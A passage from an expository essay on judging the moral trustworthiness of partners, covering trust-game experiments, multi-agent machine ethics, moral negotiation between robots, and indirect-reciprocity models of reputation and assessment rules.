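None of these trust games shows whether the favored partners were more trustworthy. Everett and colleagues say this remains an open question. Bostyn and colleagues calculated everyone's bonus as if the trustee had returned two-thirds of the money, so their experiment could not test this.

In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial...*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) measured both how much investors sent and how much trustees returned in the trust game. Investors could keep 20 cents or send it to a trustee, who would then receive 60 cents. On average, they sent 69% of the money to people who had given the deontological answer in the trapdoor case and 58% to those who had given the consequentialist one. But the deontologists returned 33.2% of what they received and the consequentialists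 34.4%, a difference that was not significant.

These returns come to 19.9 cents from deontologists and 20.6 cents from consequentialists, compared with 20 cents for an investor who kept the money. Investors therefore gained nothing by choosing the partner most people preferred, and little or nothing by trusting anyone at all.

Only 72 people played as trustees, in groups of 34 and 38, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. In a second experiment, Capraro and colleagues asked participants to guess how much others would give to a stranger who could give nothing back. Participants guessed 30% for deontologists and 24% for consequentialists. Among 146 people, deontologists actually gave 22% and consequentialists 24%.

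These games may also measure the wrong kind of conduct. Refusing to push a stranger means not harming someone, while returning money means being generous, and a person can be strict about one and not the other. Capraro and colleagues also note that the stakes were tiny, and that consequentialists might become less trustworthy when stakes are very large. That possibility would matter to a client deciding whether to trust a broker with its largest order.

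Capraro and colleagues describe a 2017 replication by Bostyn and Roets that used imaginary games. Deontologists were no more trustworthy in a trust game, but they cooperated more in a public goods game, where four people decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Moral judgments may therefore predict some kinds of cooperation but not others.

The 2018 prisoner's dilemma experiment offers a different result, because Everett and colleagues knew both players' moral judgments. The table rearranges their figures to show how often each kind of partner cooperated.

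| Person choosing a partner | Non-consequentialist partner cooperates | Consequentialist partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consequentialist | 73% | 72% |
| Consequentialist | 55% | 81% |

Two cooperators received 3 points each, and a player who cooperated with a defector received nothing. A non-consequentialist who cooperated could therefore expect about 2.2 points from either kind of partner. A consequentialist who cooperated could expect 1.65 points from a non-consequentialist and 2.43 from another consequentialist. Yet 65% of all participants said they would prefer a non-consequentialist partner.

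In this game, moral information was useful only to consequentialists, mainly because non-consequentialists treated them worse because of their views. The information helped consequentialists predict how a partner would treat someone like them more than how cooperative that partner was in general. Only about a quarter of the participants were consequentialists, so the figures for them are less certain.

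### Judgments and real conduct

A moral record consists of actions, but most of these experiments used answers to imaginary dilemmas. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) compared such answers with what people did in a real-life trolley-style dilemma about mice. In a reply to critics, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) maintain that people's answers to a set of imaginary dilemmas were not associated with what they did about the mice. They calculate that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an association equivalent to a weak correlation of about 0.15.

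The study did not ask people for a moral judgment about the mice, so it does not prove that they acted against their principles. Someone can think it wrong to sacrifice a person but acceptable to sacrifice a mouse. The result is still discouraging for a client choosing a partner, because the client usually has to predict how the partner will act in a different situation from the one the partner talked about.

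### When a moral signal is too cheap

Anyone can say that killing is wrong, and people adjust what they say to their audience. In two studies reported in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets gave people false information about how most earlier participants had answered a dilemma. People conformed strongly to a deontological majority but very little to a consequentialist one. The researchers suggest that people are less willing to look consequentialist than deontological.

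A statement that takes little effort to make can still be informative if it is hard to fake or if people have no reason to fake it. Everett and colleagues mention that deontological judgments go together with physical signs of discomfort at harming others and with fewer antisocial personality traits. The trustees in the experiment by Capraro and colleagues had no obvious reason to disguise their views, since they answered the dilemma and then played with an investor who had already sent the money. Their answers to the trapdoor dilemma still did not predict how much of the 60 cents they returned, and dishonesty was probably not the reason.

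If people do have a reason to pretend, a signal is reliable only if opportunists would lose more than they gain by sending it, and honest people would lose less than they gain. Suppose that being trusted is worth 6 to any broker. An honest broker who reports a manipulator loses 2, but an opportunist who does so loses 9, because the opportunist relies on the manipulator for business. Reporting therefore leaves honest brokers with a net gain of 4 and would leave opportunists with a net loss of 3, so a client can trust the brokers that report. If every broker lost 2 by reporting, they would all report, and if every broker lost 9, none would. Either way, the client could not tell honest brokers from opportunists.

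Punishing wrongdoers seems to work as a signal of trustworthiness among people. Everett and colleagues cite a study by Jordan, Bloom and Rand, which found that people trust those willing to punish others for unfairness, and that these punishers are more trustworthy. An investor who sent more money to punishers should therefore earn more. Punishing is also closer to what a moral record contains than an opinion about trolleys, because it is something people do, usually at some loss to themselves.

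Everett and colleagues suggest, as a possibility for others to test, that the fear of looking like a hypocrite could make even stating an absolute moral rule risky for someone who expects to lie. On their account, a person who says "always be honest" has no excuse when caught lying, while a consequentialist can argue that the lie was for the best. Suppose an opportunist gains 6 from the extra trust the statement brings and loses 20 if exposed as a hypocrite. The opportunist comes out ahead on average only if the chance of exposure is below 30%. In a single anonymous game, nobody will expose the liar, so the statement carries too little risk to separate honest people from opportunists.

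Moral judgment might also help a group by making its members behave better, even when it is a poor way to pick partners. Simpson, Harrell and Willer (2013), in *Hidden Paths from Morality to Cooperation*, argue that the moral judgments group members make about one another promote both trust and trustworthiness.

### How people choose artificial partners

People also use moral information when the partner is a machine. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), 89 participants worked with five artificial agents whose values resembled their own to different degrees. They put more trust in agents whose values they rated as more similar to theirs. This fits the assumption behind Chhogyal and colleagues' formula. But the same people rated both similarity and trust, so someone who liked an agent for another reason could have given it high scores on both.

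Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, studied programs that give moral advice. People trusted advisers less when they were utilitarian (utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism), and they expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. People may therefore trust a program less before it gives any advice. They also rated human advisers as more trustworthy even when the advice was identical. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine, people trusted both kinds of adviser more when they followed moral rules, especially in cases of direct harm.

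How a machine presents its advice also matters. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a more recent experiment with a warm chatbot and a competent one. When little was at stake, people generally found the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In serious cases, they attributed more moral agency to the competent one, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. This complicates Myers and Everett's finding, although attributing moral agency to a chatbot is not the same as trusting it.

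These studies measure what people think of artificial partners. They do not show that an agent with similar values, or one that gives rule-based advice, serves its users better. Good performance would not show that an agent is moral either. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, draw on the argument that an artificial agent can become more intelligent without becoming more moral.

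### What does not carry over to software agents

The links between people's judgments and their feelings may not exist in software. A person who refuses to push the stranger off the footbridge may also feel uncomfortable about hurting anyone, and this discomfort could affect how they treat a partner. A trading program that gives the same answer may just contain a rule about footbridges, which its designer could quickly add without changing how the program handles a client's money.

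Fear of exposure also works differently for programs, which feel no shame at being called hypocrites. A program's owner may care about lost business, but only if the bad record stays attached to the owner when the program changes its name.

A software judge also does not have to copy people's preference for partners who agree with them. Participants in the experiments responded naturally to a partner's opinion, but a designer can decide whether agreement should count at all, and can test whether it predicts whether a partner will deliver before giving it any weight.

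Software is easier to test this way than people are, because a researcher can run the same program through thousands of dilemmas and trades and check directly whether its judgments match its conduct. In Cointe and colleagues' model, the two should match unless the agent's beliefs change. But the test result would be of little use to a client if the owner later replaced the program.

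## Dealing with partners who hold a different moral theory

When a partner holds a different moral theory, a judge can apply its own theory, check whether the partner lives by the partner's theory, or apply a code that both accept. The verdict often depends on which standard the judge uses.

### Choosing a standard

Cointe and colleagues call a judgment "blind" if the judge knows only what the other agent did and has to rely on its own beliefs, desires, values, rules and principles. In a fully informed judgment, the judge replaces all of these with the other agent's. Cointe and colleagues suggest that this can show whether an agent lives up to an ethics it has declared publicly. A judge can also apply the code of a profession it doesn't belong to, as when a patient judges a doctor by the code of medical ethics.

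Suppose a judge values honesty, objects to nuclear power and has no view on oil. All the brokers in its market have accepted a code that forbids only fraud. The table shows how the judge would assess four of them.

| Broker | By the judge's theory | By the broker's own theory | By the shared code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain: sees nothing wrong with fraud and commits it | Fails | Passes | Fails |
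| Hypocrite: professes honesty and commits fraud | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Dissenter: honest, and trades EDF because it approves of nuclear power | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Backslider: honest with clients, but trades oil shares against its own rules | Passes | Fails | Passes |

If the judge evaluates brokers by its own theory, it rejects both the dissenter and the villain, although only the villain is likely to steal from it. It also accepts the backslider without noticing that the backslider breaks its own rules, perhaps whenever the profit is large enough.

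If the judge uses each broker's own theory, it notices the backslider and the hypocrite but accepts the villain. This standard also favors lax theories, since an agent with no moral rules can't break any. A pass means the agent is consistent and so easier to predict, but the judge still has to look at what the theory permits, because the behavior a client could predict from the villain's rules is fraud.

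Only the shared code distinguishes a partner with a different moral theory from an unethical one, and it fails to do so when the wrongdoing is something it does not cover. For example, if the code defined fraud only as cheating one's own clients, a broker that manipulates the market would pass.

To judge an agent by its own theory, the judge also has to know that theory. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents*, suggest that agents could tell one another their ethics, or infer it from how often an agent respects or breaks a given rule. However, inference can hide hypocrisy. If a broker claims to oppose fraud but commits it, the judge may infer from the frauds that the broker has no rule against fraud, and so find that it follows its own theory. The judge can avoid this by relying on what the broker declared, or by inferring the theory from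 earlier actions and testing it on later ones.

### Disagreements about facts and about morals

Sometimes a judge condemns a partner only because the two disagree about the facts. In Cointe and colleagues' Robin Hood program, Robin believes that Paul is the only poor man, so he should give money to Paul. Little John gives money to Peter, and Robin judges Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin judges the gift again using Little John's beliefs, he finds it ethical.

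The two men agreed on helping the poor but disagreed about who was poor. Friar Tuck's quarrel with Robin over robbing a rich man is different because Tuck already knows that the victim is rich. Adopting Robin's beliefs would therefore not change Tuck's verdict. To agree with Robin, he would have to adopt Robin's moral rules.

A judge can use this method to find out whether its disagreement with a partner is about facts or morals. It keeps its own morals, replaces its factual beliefs with the partner's, and judges the partner again. If the partner now passes, the disagreement is about facts, and better evidence might settle it.

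Little John's belief could still be false. If Peter is rich, Little John meant well but wasted the money, and a client might not want him to hand out its donations until he is better informed. A judge should be more suspicious if a partner's mistakes always happen to be profitable, as when a broker keeps "believing" that its best-performing shares have nothing to do with nuclear power.

Robin's blind verdict was also needlessly harsh. In the program, another agent's action counts as unethical unless the same action would be right for Robin at that moment. Only giving to Paul meets that test, so Robin would also condemn another agent for courting Marian, even though courting her breaks none of Robin's moral rules. A fairer judge would apply its own morals but also consider the other agent's desires and abilities.

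Judges can also give very different scores when they agree on all the facts. Suppose a trader makes seven EDF trades and three Legrand trades, all with equal weight. Two judges know that EDF produces nuclear energy, and each counts a trade as conforming unless it goes against the judge's values. One values renewable energy, which EDF trades go against under the rules described earlier, so it approves of only the three Legrand trades and gives the trader an image of 0.3, which counts as faulty. The other values fighting climate change and has no objection to nuclear power, so it approves of all ten trades and gives an image of 1.0. Exchanging beliefs would not bring their scores closer, and an agent that heard only the scores could not work out what the trader had done.

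A client can learn more by scoring the trader against the trader's own theory. If the trader trades EDF because it thinks nuclear power is good for the climate, it also scores 1.0 by its own standard. If it advertises itself as an opponent of nuclear power, it scores 0.3, and even clients that don't care about nuclear power may want to know that its advertising is false.

### How strictness shrinks the pool

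Suppose a market has 20 agents, five for each of four moral theories, which allows 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 possible partnerships. If agents accept only partners who share their theory, each group of five allows 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 partnerships, so 40 remain across the four groups. If the theories form two compatible pairs, the market splits into two groups of ten with 45 possible partnerships each, so 90 remain.

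A smaller pool also makes it harder to find a partner with the right skills. The last column of the table assumes that each agent has an independent one-in-five chance of being able to do a particular job.

| Who accepts whom | Possible pairs | Partners for each agent | Chance that at least one can do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts everyone | 190 | 19 | 99% |
| Two compatible pairs of theories | 90 | 9 | 87% |
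| Own theory only | 40 | 4 | 59% |

Two agents can be partners only if each accepts the other, and acceptance can be one-sided. Little John has a rule against stealing from the poor, and Tuck has a rule against stealing from anyone. Cointe and colleagues ask whether Little John should consider Tuck fully ethical, since anyone who keeps Tuck's rule also keeps Little John's. Tuck has no such reason to approve of Little John, whose rule allows him to rob the rich, so Tuck may refuse a partnership that Little John would accept.

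Refusing a partner also means losing the gains from trading with it. Muldoon, Borgida and Cuffaro (2012), in *The conditions of tolerance*, look for rational motives for tolerance using David Ricardo's model of trade, in which two parties can both gain even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose a strict environmental firm can analyze 6 companies or execute 6 orders in an hour, while a firm with other views can analyze 1 company or execute 3 orders. If the second firm spends an hour on orders instead of analysis, it executes 3 more orders and analyzes 1 fewer company. The environmental firm can then execute 3 fewer orders and analyze 3 more companies. Together they complete the same number of orders and 2 more analyses. If the environmental firm refuses to trade, it loses its share of this gain, though it may decide that its principles are worth more.

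### Clustering and unfair exclusion

Agents that choose partners by their ethics tend to form groups. In Cointe and colleagues' story, Robin and Little John notice that their ethics are similar and form the Merry Men, while the Sheriff of Nottingham gathers agents that consider all theft immoral. A group can have its own ethics even if nobody writes it down, because its members behave and judge alike.

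Agents can cooperate more easily when they group with others like themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation between language-model agents. But if agents treat their own kind better, even members of a group with terrible ethics will find that they are each other's best partners. Their good records with one another are then weak evidence of how they would treat an outsider.

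Small groups suffer most from exclusion. Suppose 14 of the 20 agents hold one theory, and three other theories have two adherents each. If every agent accepts only partners who share its theory, 94 pairs remain, more than twice as many as with equal groups. But each agent in the majority has 13 possible partners, while every other agent has one. An honest agent with an unusual theory might find no partner.

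An agent can also lose partners because of the group it belongs to. When Tuck joins the Merry Men, the Sheriff may think worse of him without having seen him steal. Membership is some evidence, since the Merry Men do rob people, but Tuck's own conduct is better evidence. If everyone refuses to deal with him, he can't build a performance record that might change their minds.

### The case for screening

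Accepting everyone can be worse than being too strict. In the optional prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two cooperators get 2 each, a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0, and players who stay out get 1.5. Suppose the 20 agents are again split evenly among four theories. When they play, agents with one theory always defect and the rest always cooperate. The table shows what a cooperative agent earns if it meets each of the other 19 once and all of them are willing to play.

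| Policy | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 14 × 2 + 5 × 0 | 28 |
| Accept nobody | 19 × 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Accept only its own theory | 4 × 2 + 15 × 1.5 | 30.5 |
| Refuse only the theory whose agents defect | 14 × 2 + 5 × 1.5 | 35.5 |

An agent earns more by accepting only partners who share its moral theory than by accepting everyone. It earns even more if it can tell partners who hold the harmful theory from those whose theories are merely different. An agent that judges partners only by its own theory may not make this distinction, because it can reject both groups for breaking its rules.

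*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a simulation in which language models played agents of four moral types: selfish, kin-focused, reciprocal and universal. Universal agents invited all types to join them. The other three types, including the selfish agents, sent significantly fewer invitations to selfish and kin-focused agents. The selfish agents probably preferred partners that would treat them well, since they did not simply look for others like themselves.

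*Trust, Trade, and Moral Progress* (Anomaly, 2017) argues for institutions that reward trustworthy people, and points out that trade leads people to interact with others from different backgrounds. On this view, a market should exclude villains but not dissenters. If it rewarded agreement instead, dissenters would have a reason to hide their views, and judges would find it harder to learn what their partners valued.

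### Minimum rules and limited trust

Agents with different theories can agree on a few minimum rules and judge one another only by those. Cointe and colleagues describe groups that admit only agents that follow a code. For example, agents might have to follow the code of medical ethics to gain access to patients' data. If all 20 agents in the market accept a rule against fraud, all 190 pairs are possible again. Each additional rule may protect members better but can also drive agents away. If the code also banned trading in nuclear companies and half the agents refused to sign, the 10 remaining members could form only 45 pairs.

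Some evidence suggests that people accept this kind of arrangement. *Group Tolerance Linked to Perceptions of Fairness and Harm* (Wereschagin, 2017) describes a study of groups in tension or conflict. People were willing to share a society with groups that held different beliefs, as long as they thought those groups shared a commitment to values such as fairness. However, sharing a society with someone takes less trust than giving them money to invest, so a market would probably need more specific rules.

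A member can still have stricter personal standards than the group. Tuck could join the Merry Men and do only what both his ethics and theirs allow, which in the example means giving to the poor. The group could take his objections into account when it assigns roles, so that he never has to choose between robbing someone and disobeying.

A judge can also limit its trust to one kind of task, using what Cointe and colleagues call moral trust. The judge that gave the EDF trader 0.3 could refuse to let it manage an environmental fund but still trust it to report prices, if the trader had a good record of honesty. This works less well if the same fault affects several tasks, since a trader that lies to regulators may also lie about prices. It also doesn't satisfy a judge that objects to supporting the trader at all, because the trader could use its fee for reporting prices to buy more EDF shares.

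### Negotiating over ethics

Moral disagreement can make a deal possible. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, explains that people with different moral views can sometimes make an exchange that each thinks is an improvement by their own view. For example, a fund that objects strongly to nuclear power and mildly to coal could agree to give up a coal company if a fund with the opposite priorities gives up the nuclear operator EDF. Each fund has to trust the other to keep its promise, but neither has to approve of the other's moral theory.

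Agents could also negotiate the rules themselves. Nallur and Collier (2019), in *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, propose a tournament in which agents play different games, such as 100 rounds of one game followed by 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents can simulate the consequences of their actions and recognize one another from game to game. Between games, an agent can propose a rule for how to behave in a given context, and the others accept or reject it. If the agreed behavior persists over repeated games, it becomes part of their code of conduct.

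Nallur and Collier report no results, so it is unclear what codes would emerge. They argue that a rule that fails strategically would not survive, but a rule can survive without being fair. They also acknowledge that negotiating strength affects what the agents learn. An agent that others can't do without might get a code that suits it.

In *RobEthiChor*, Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a negotiation system and tested it on real robots. In their main example, two robots are each taking a passenger in a wheelchair through an airport, and they reach an elevator with room for only one passenger. Each passenger has used an app to grade how much various needs should count. Alice gives 2 points to being elderly, 3 to being injured and 5 to a boarding emergency. She is injured and anxious about flying, so her own needs add up to 4 by her grades.

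Bob's robot begins by revealing that he is elderly. Alice's robot scores his need using Alice's grades and subtracts the score for her own needs, which gives 2 − 4 = −2, so it refuses to let Bob go first. Alice's robot then reveals her injury, but Bob's robot refuses too and adds that his flight is about to leave. The score is now 2 + 5 − 4 = 3, which is positive, so Alice's robot lets Bob go first. The robots never exchange the grades, and they reveal needs one at a time to protect privacy. Each robot uses only its own passenger's ethics, so Alice gives way because she herself thinks emergencies should come first.

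Memon and colleagues tested the system with ten invented users, who made 45 pairs. Each pair negotiated four times in an airport and four times in a hospital.

| Setting | Runs that ended in agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 140 of 180 | 77.8% |
| Hospital | 132 of 180 | 73.3% |

A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average, and every outcome matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand. Each pair got the same result every time it negotiated in the same setting, so the figures amount to 35 and 33 pairs out of 45. Sixteen pairs got different results in the hospital and the airport. When robots can't agree, they fall back on a rule such as first come, first served.

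The experiment shows that the software works quickly and follows the users' grades. Memon and colleagues still have to find out whether real users would accept the results, and to extend the system to more than two robots at a time.

The system may also be easy to exploit. A passenger who falsely reported an emergency would win more often. So would one who gave 5 points to his own needs and 1 to everyone else's, because his robot would rarely give way. Passengers who gave more points to other people's needs would often wait for him. If the same robots met repeatedly, they could keep records of false claims and disregard later claims from the passengers who made them.

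Negotiation might also change the negotiators' values. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, a 2025 paper, describes debates between language models about moral cases. When models first disagreed and later reached consensus, the similarity of the values they invoked rose by 30–60%. The influence was not always mutual. GPT, which seldom changed its verdict, showed no significant tendency to adopt Gemini's values. An owner who has carefully chosen an agent's values may not want it to adopt those of a partner that rarely changes its verdicts.

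Two agents can also reach an agreement at the expense of others. The manipulating broker and its client might both accept a rule that ignores harm to other traders. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists as an open question how negotiation can include people affected only indirectly without becoming too slow to be practical. Until someone answers it, a market could require every agreement to respect a minimum rule against harming outsiders.

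## How disagreement between judges spreads through reputations

Two judges who disagree about one agent may come to disagree about everyone who deals with it. If one client thinks a broker is manipulative and another thinks it is honest, they will probably also disagree about a third client that places orders through the broker. The theory of indirect reciprocity describes mathematically how such disagreements spread and how agents can contain them.

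Agents practice direct reciprocity when they help those who have helped them. In indirect reciprocity, they help those in good standing, and an agent's own standing depends on whom it helps, so the reward for helping comes from third parties. Researchers use indirect reciprocity to explain why human strangers cooperate, but a program could also follow the simple rules in its models.

### The donation game and four assessment rules

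In the donation game, a donor decides whether to help a recipient. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, *b*. If the donor refuses, neither payoff changes. Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 5. Two agents that help each other once gain 4 each, but either could gain 5 by accepting help and giving none, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The models usually pair agents at random, so an agent can rarely repay whoever helped it.

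Unconditional cooperators help everyone, defectors help nobody, and discriminators help only recipients they consider good. Over time, agents copy the strategies that earn more.

A judge that watches a donor uses an assessment rule to decide whether the donor is now good or bad. Four rules appear most often in this research.

| What the donor does | Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
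|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

The rules are the same on how to treat good recipients, and together they cover every possible pair of verdicts on how to treat bad ones.

*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with Scoring, which ignores the recipient's standing. Discriminators lose their good standing when they refuse to help defectors, but unconditional cooperators never lose theirs. Unconditional cooperators can therefore replace discriminators, and defectors can then exploit the cooperators. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a donor can refuse to help a defector and still be judged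 good.

Both of these rules belong to the "leading eight", a set of strategies that Ohtsuki and Iwasa showed can sustain cooperation if all judges share one opinion of each agent. The other six also take the donor's own standing into account. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) analyzes a population of discriminators with shared opinions and two kinds of error. Donors who mean to help fail 2% of the time, and judges record the wrong verdict 2% of the time. Under either rule, more than 90% of interactions are still cooperative, and defectors can't invade as long as *b* is more than about 1.06 times *c*.

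### How one disagreement leads to another

Under private assessment, each judge keeps its own opinions. According to *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022), these opinions may differ because judges see different interactions, make separate mistakes or use different assessment rules.

Suppose Ann, Cora and Dan all use Stern Judging. Ann thinks Bob is bad and refuses to help him. Cora also thinks Bob is bad, so she approves of Ann. Dan thinks Bob is good, so he condemns Ann for refusing. When Ann later needs help, Dan refuses her. Cora thinks well of Ann and condemns Dan, while anyone who shares Dan's low opinion of Ann approves of him. They have all applied the rule correctly, but their disagreement about Bob has spread to Ann and Dan.

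How easily disagreement spreads depends on the rule the judges use. If two judges disagree about a recipient, then under Stern Judging they will also disagree about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Under Simple Standing they will disagree about the donor only if the donor refuses, and under Shunning only if the donor helps. Under Scoring, disagreement about the recipient doesn't spread to the donor, because the recipient's standing doesn't affect how the donor is judged.

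To measure disagreement, let *g* be the share of all opinions that are good, and *g*₂ the chance that two randomly chosen judges both hold a good opinion of the same agent. The chance that the first judge thinks the agent good and the second thinks it bad is *g* − *g*₂. The opposite case is equally likely, so:

disagreement = 2(*g* − *g*₂)

Let *g* be the probability that a judge considers a randomly chosen agent good, and *g*₂ the probability that two judges both do. If *g* is 0.8 and the judges form their opinions independently, *g*₂ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and they disagree 32% of the time. If they share all their opinions, *g*₂ is also 0.8 and they never disagree. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019), the source of both quantities, gives disagreement as *g* − *g*₂, which counts the cases where the first judge considers the agent good and the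 second doesn't, but not the reverse.

Under Stern Judging, if nobody makes a mistake, a judge approves of a discriminating donor exactly when they have the same opinion of the recipient. The next value of *g* is therefore 1 minus the current rate of disagreement. If independent judges start with *g* at 0.8, they disagree 32% of the time, so only 68% of their next opinions are good.

The table shows a population of discriminators in which 99% of opinions are good at the start. At each update, every judge forms a new opinion of every agent after watching one of that agent's actions, and no two judges watch the same action. The values in the last column come from the equations of Radzvilavicius and colleagues, with both error rates set to 2%.

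| Rule | Good opinions after 4 updates, no errors | After 8 updates, no errors | In the long run, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 99% | 99% | 83% |
| Scoring | 99% | 99% | 34% |
| Stern Judging | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | 85% | 8% | 2% |

Under Stern Judging, the share of bad opinions rises from 1% to 2%, 4%, 7% and 14%, and eventually settles at 50%. At that point, judges disagree half the time and their opinions are no more informative than coin tosses. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) likewise finds that agreement under Stern Judging tends to fall to a minimum when assessment is private. But agreement alone doesn't make opinions informative. Under Shunning, judges eventually agree 96% of the time because they think almost everyone is bad.

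Scoring spreads the consequences of mistakes, but not disagreement between judges. A donor who fails to help by accident gets a bad reputation, and so does any discriminator who then refuses to help that donor.

### The leading eight under private assessment

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated all of the leading eight strategies with private opinions. In one set of simulations, each population had 90 agents: 30 followers of one of the eight, 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 defectors. An onlooker had a 90% chance of seeing each donor's decision and misread 5% of the decisions it saw. Hilbe and colleagues recorded which agents the followers considered good over two million interactions.

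In a second set, 50 agents could copy more successful strategies, with *b* at 5 and *c* at 1. The last column of the table shows how often the population followed the strategy, rather than cooperating or defecting unconditionally.

| Strategy | Own followers considered good | Defectors considered good | Share of time the strategy prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent Standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
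| Staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| Simple Standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 49.5% | 0% |

Followers of Stern Judging couldn't tell one another from defectors. Followers of Simple Standing thought well of one another, but also of many defectors, because a defector gains good standing by refusing to help another bad agent. Under Staying, a donor who meets a bad recipient keeps its existing standing, so defectors gain nothing by refusing one another.

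Under Consistent Standing, a good donor should refuse to help a bad recipient, but a bad donor should help one. This gives bad agents a way to recover their reputation. It was the only one of the eight that could compete with both unconditional strategies. Even so, its followers considered 43% of their fellow followers bad, and cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

Hilbe and colleagues also worked out what happens after a single disagreement, when one agent thinks badly of one other, all other opinions are good, and nobody makes any further mistakes. Under four of the eight strategies, the population always returns to full agreement. Under Stern Judging, the disagreement leads to one further refusal on average, and the population may split permanently into two groups that each approve only of their own members. The split lasts because each group counts its refusals to help the other as good conduct.

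### Why independent opinions can't sustain cooperation

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved that no cooperative assessment rule is evolutionarily stable when judges' opinions are statistically independent, because a donor cannot use its own opinion of a recipient to predict what onlookers think. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob, but she knows only hers, so she gains nothing by treating recipients she considers good differently from those she considers bad.

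Her standing therefore depends only on how often she helps. Let *P* be how much one act of help increases the chance that others will help her. She loses *c* by helping and gains *b* × *P* on average. If *b* × *P* is greater than *c*, she should help everyone, and if it is less, she should help nobody. Either way, being a discriminator is not the best strategy. If the two are equal, all strategies earn the same, and any of them can drift into the population.

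Suppose judges record the wrong verdict 2% of the time and donors make no mistakes. Under Simple Standing, 87.5% of opinions are good in the long run. A judge who thinks well of the recipient approves of the donor 98% of the time if the donor helps and 2% of the time if it refuses. The donor's choice doesn't affect the opinion of a judge who thinks badly of the recipient. *P* is therefore 0.875 × 0.96 = 0.84. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, an act of help brings in 4.2, so unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators and can replace them, which lets defectors invade.

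Under Stern Judging, half the judges approve of helping any given recipient and the other half condemn it. *P* is then zero, so it is best to help nobody.

The proof covers populations with at most two strategies, so it leaves open whether a mixture of three or more could be stable. It also doesn't apply when opinions are correlated, and Murase and Hilbe find that cooperation becomes easier to establish as the correlation increases.

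### Groups with different assessment rules

In Kessinger and colleagues' model, agents share opinions within a group but not between groups, and the groups may use different assessment rules. Everyone plays the donation game with everyone else.

Disagreement harms relations between groups even when they use the same rule. When two equal groups both use Stern Judging, judges consider 97% of their own group good but only 47% of the other. With Simple Standing, the figures are 96% and 90%, because judges who use it don't condemn outsiders for helping someone the judges consider bad.

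When one group uses Stern Judging and the other Simple Standing, both groups approve of 96% of their own members. The Simple Standing group approves of 83% of the Stern Judging group, but the Stern Judging group approves of only 75% of the Simple Standing group. The Stern Judging group therefore gets more help from the other group than it gives back. If agents can move to whichever group earns more, this advantage makes the Stern Judging group grow, even if it starts out smaller, as long as it isn't too small. Once everyone has joined one group, they share the same opinions and cooperation recovers.

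If agents can't change groups, adding groups makes cooperation less stable. Under Stern Judging, when *b* is twice *c*, a population of discriminators resists defectors only if more than 67% of opinions are good. With two groups, the average is 72%, so a third group could lower it by only about five points before defectors could invade. If agents mostly interact within their own group, disagreement does less damage, but they lose the benefits of dealing with outsiders.

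Stern Judging loses its advantage if members of a group don't share opinions. When the groups differ only in their assessment rule and everyone judges privately, Simple Standing outcompetes the other three rules across a range of values of *b*.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares several ways of forming opinions in a population of discriminators who use Stern Judging, again with both error rates at 2%. The figures follow from the equations of Radzvilavicius, Kessinger, Michel-Mata and their colleagues.

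| How judges form opinions | Good opinions | Disagreement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each from one action, alone | 50% | 50% | Nothing extra |
| Shared within each of two groups | 72% | 27% | Gossip or a rater in each group |
| From the donor's point of view, half the time | 83% | 28% | Knowing what the donor thought |
| From the donor's point of view, always | 96% | 7% | Knowing what every donor thought |
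| One shared public rating | 96% | 0% | A rater that everyone accepts |
| Each from two actions, forgiving one bad one | 99.8% | 0.4% | Seeing more than one action |

These results are for a population without defectors, so they show how well each method prevents discriminators from turning on one another, but not how well it keeps defectors out.

#### Shared public ratings

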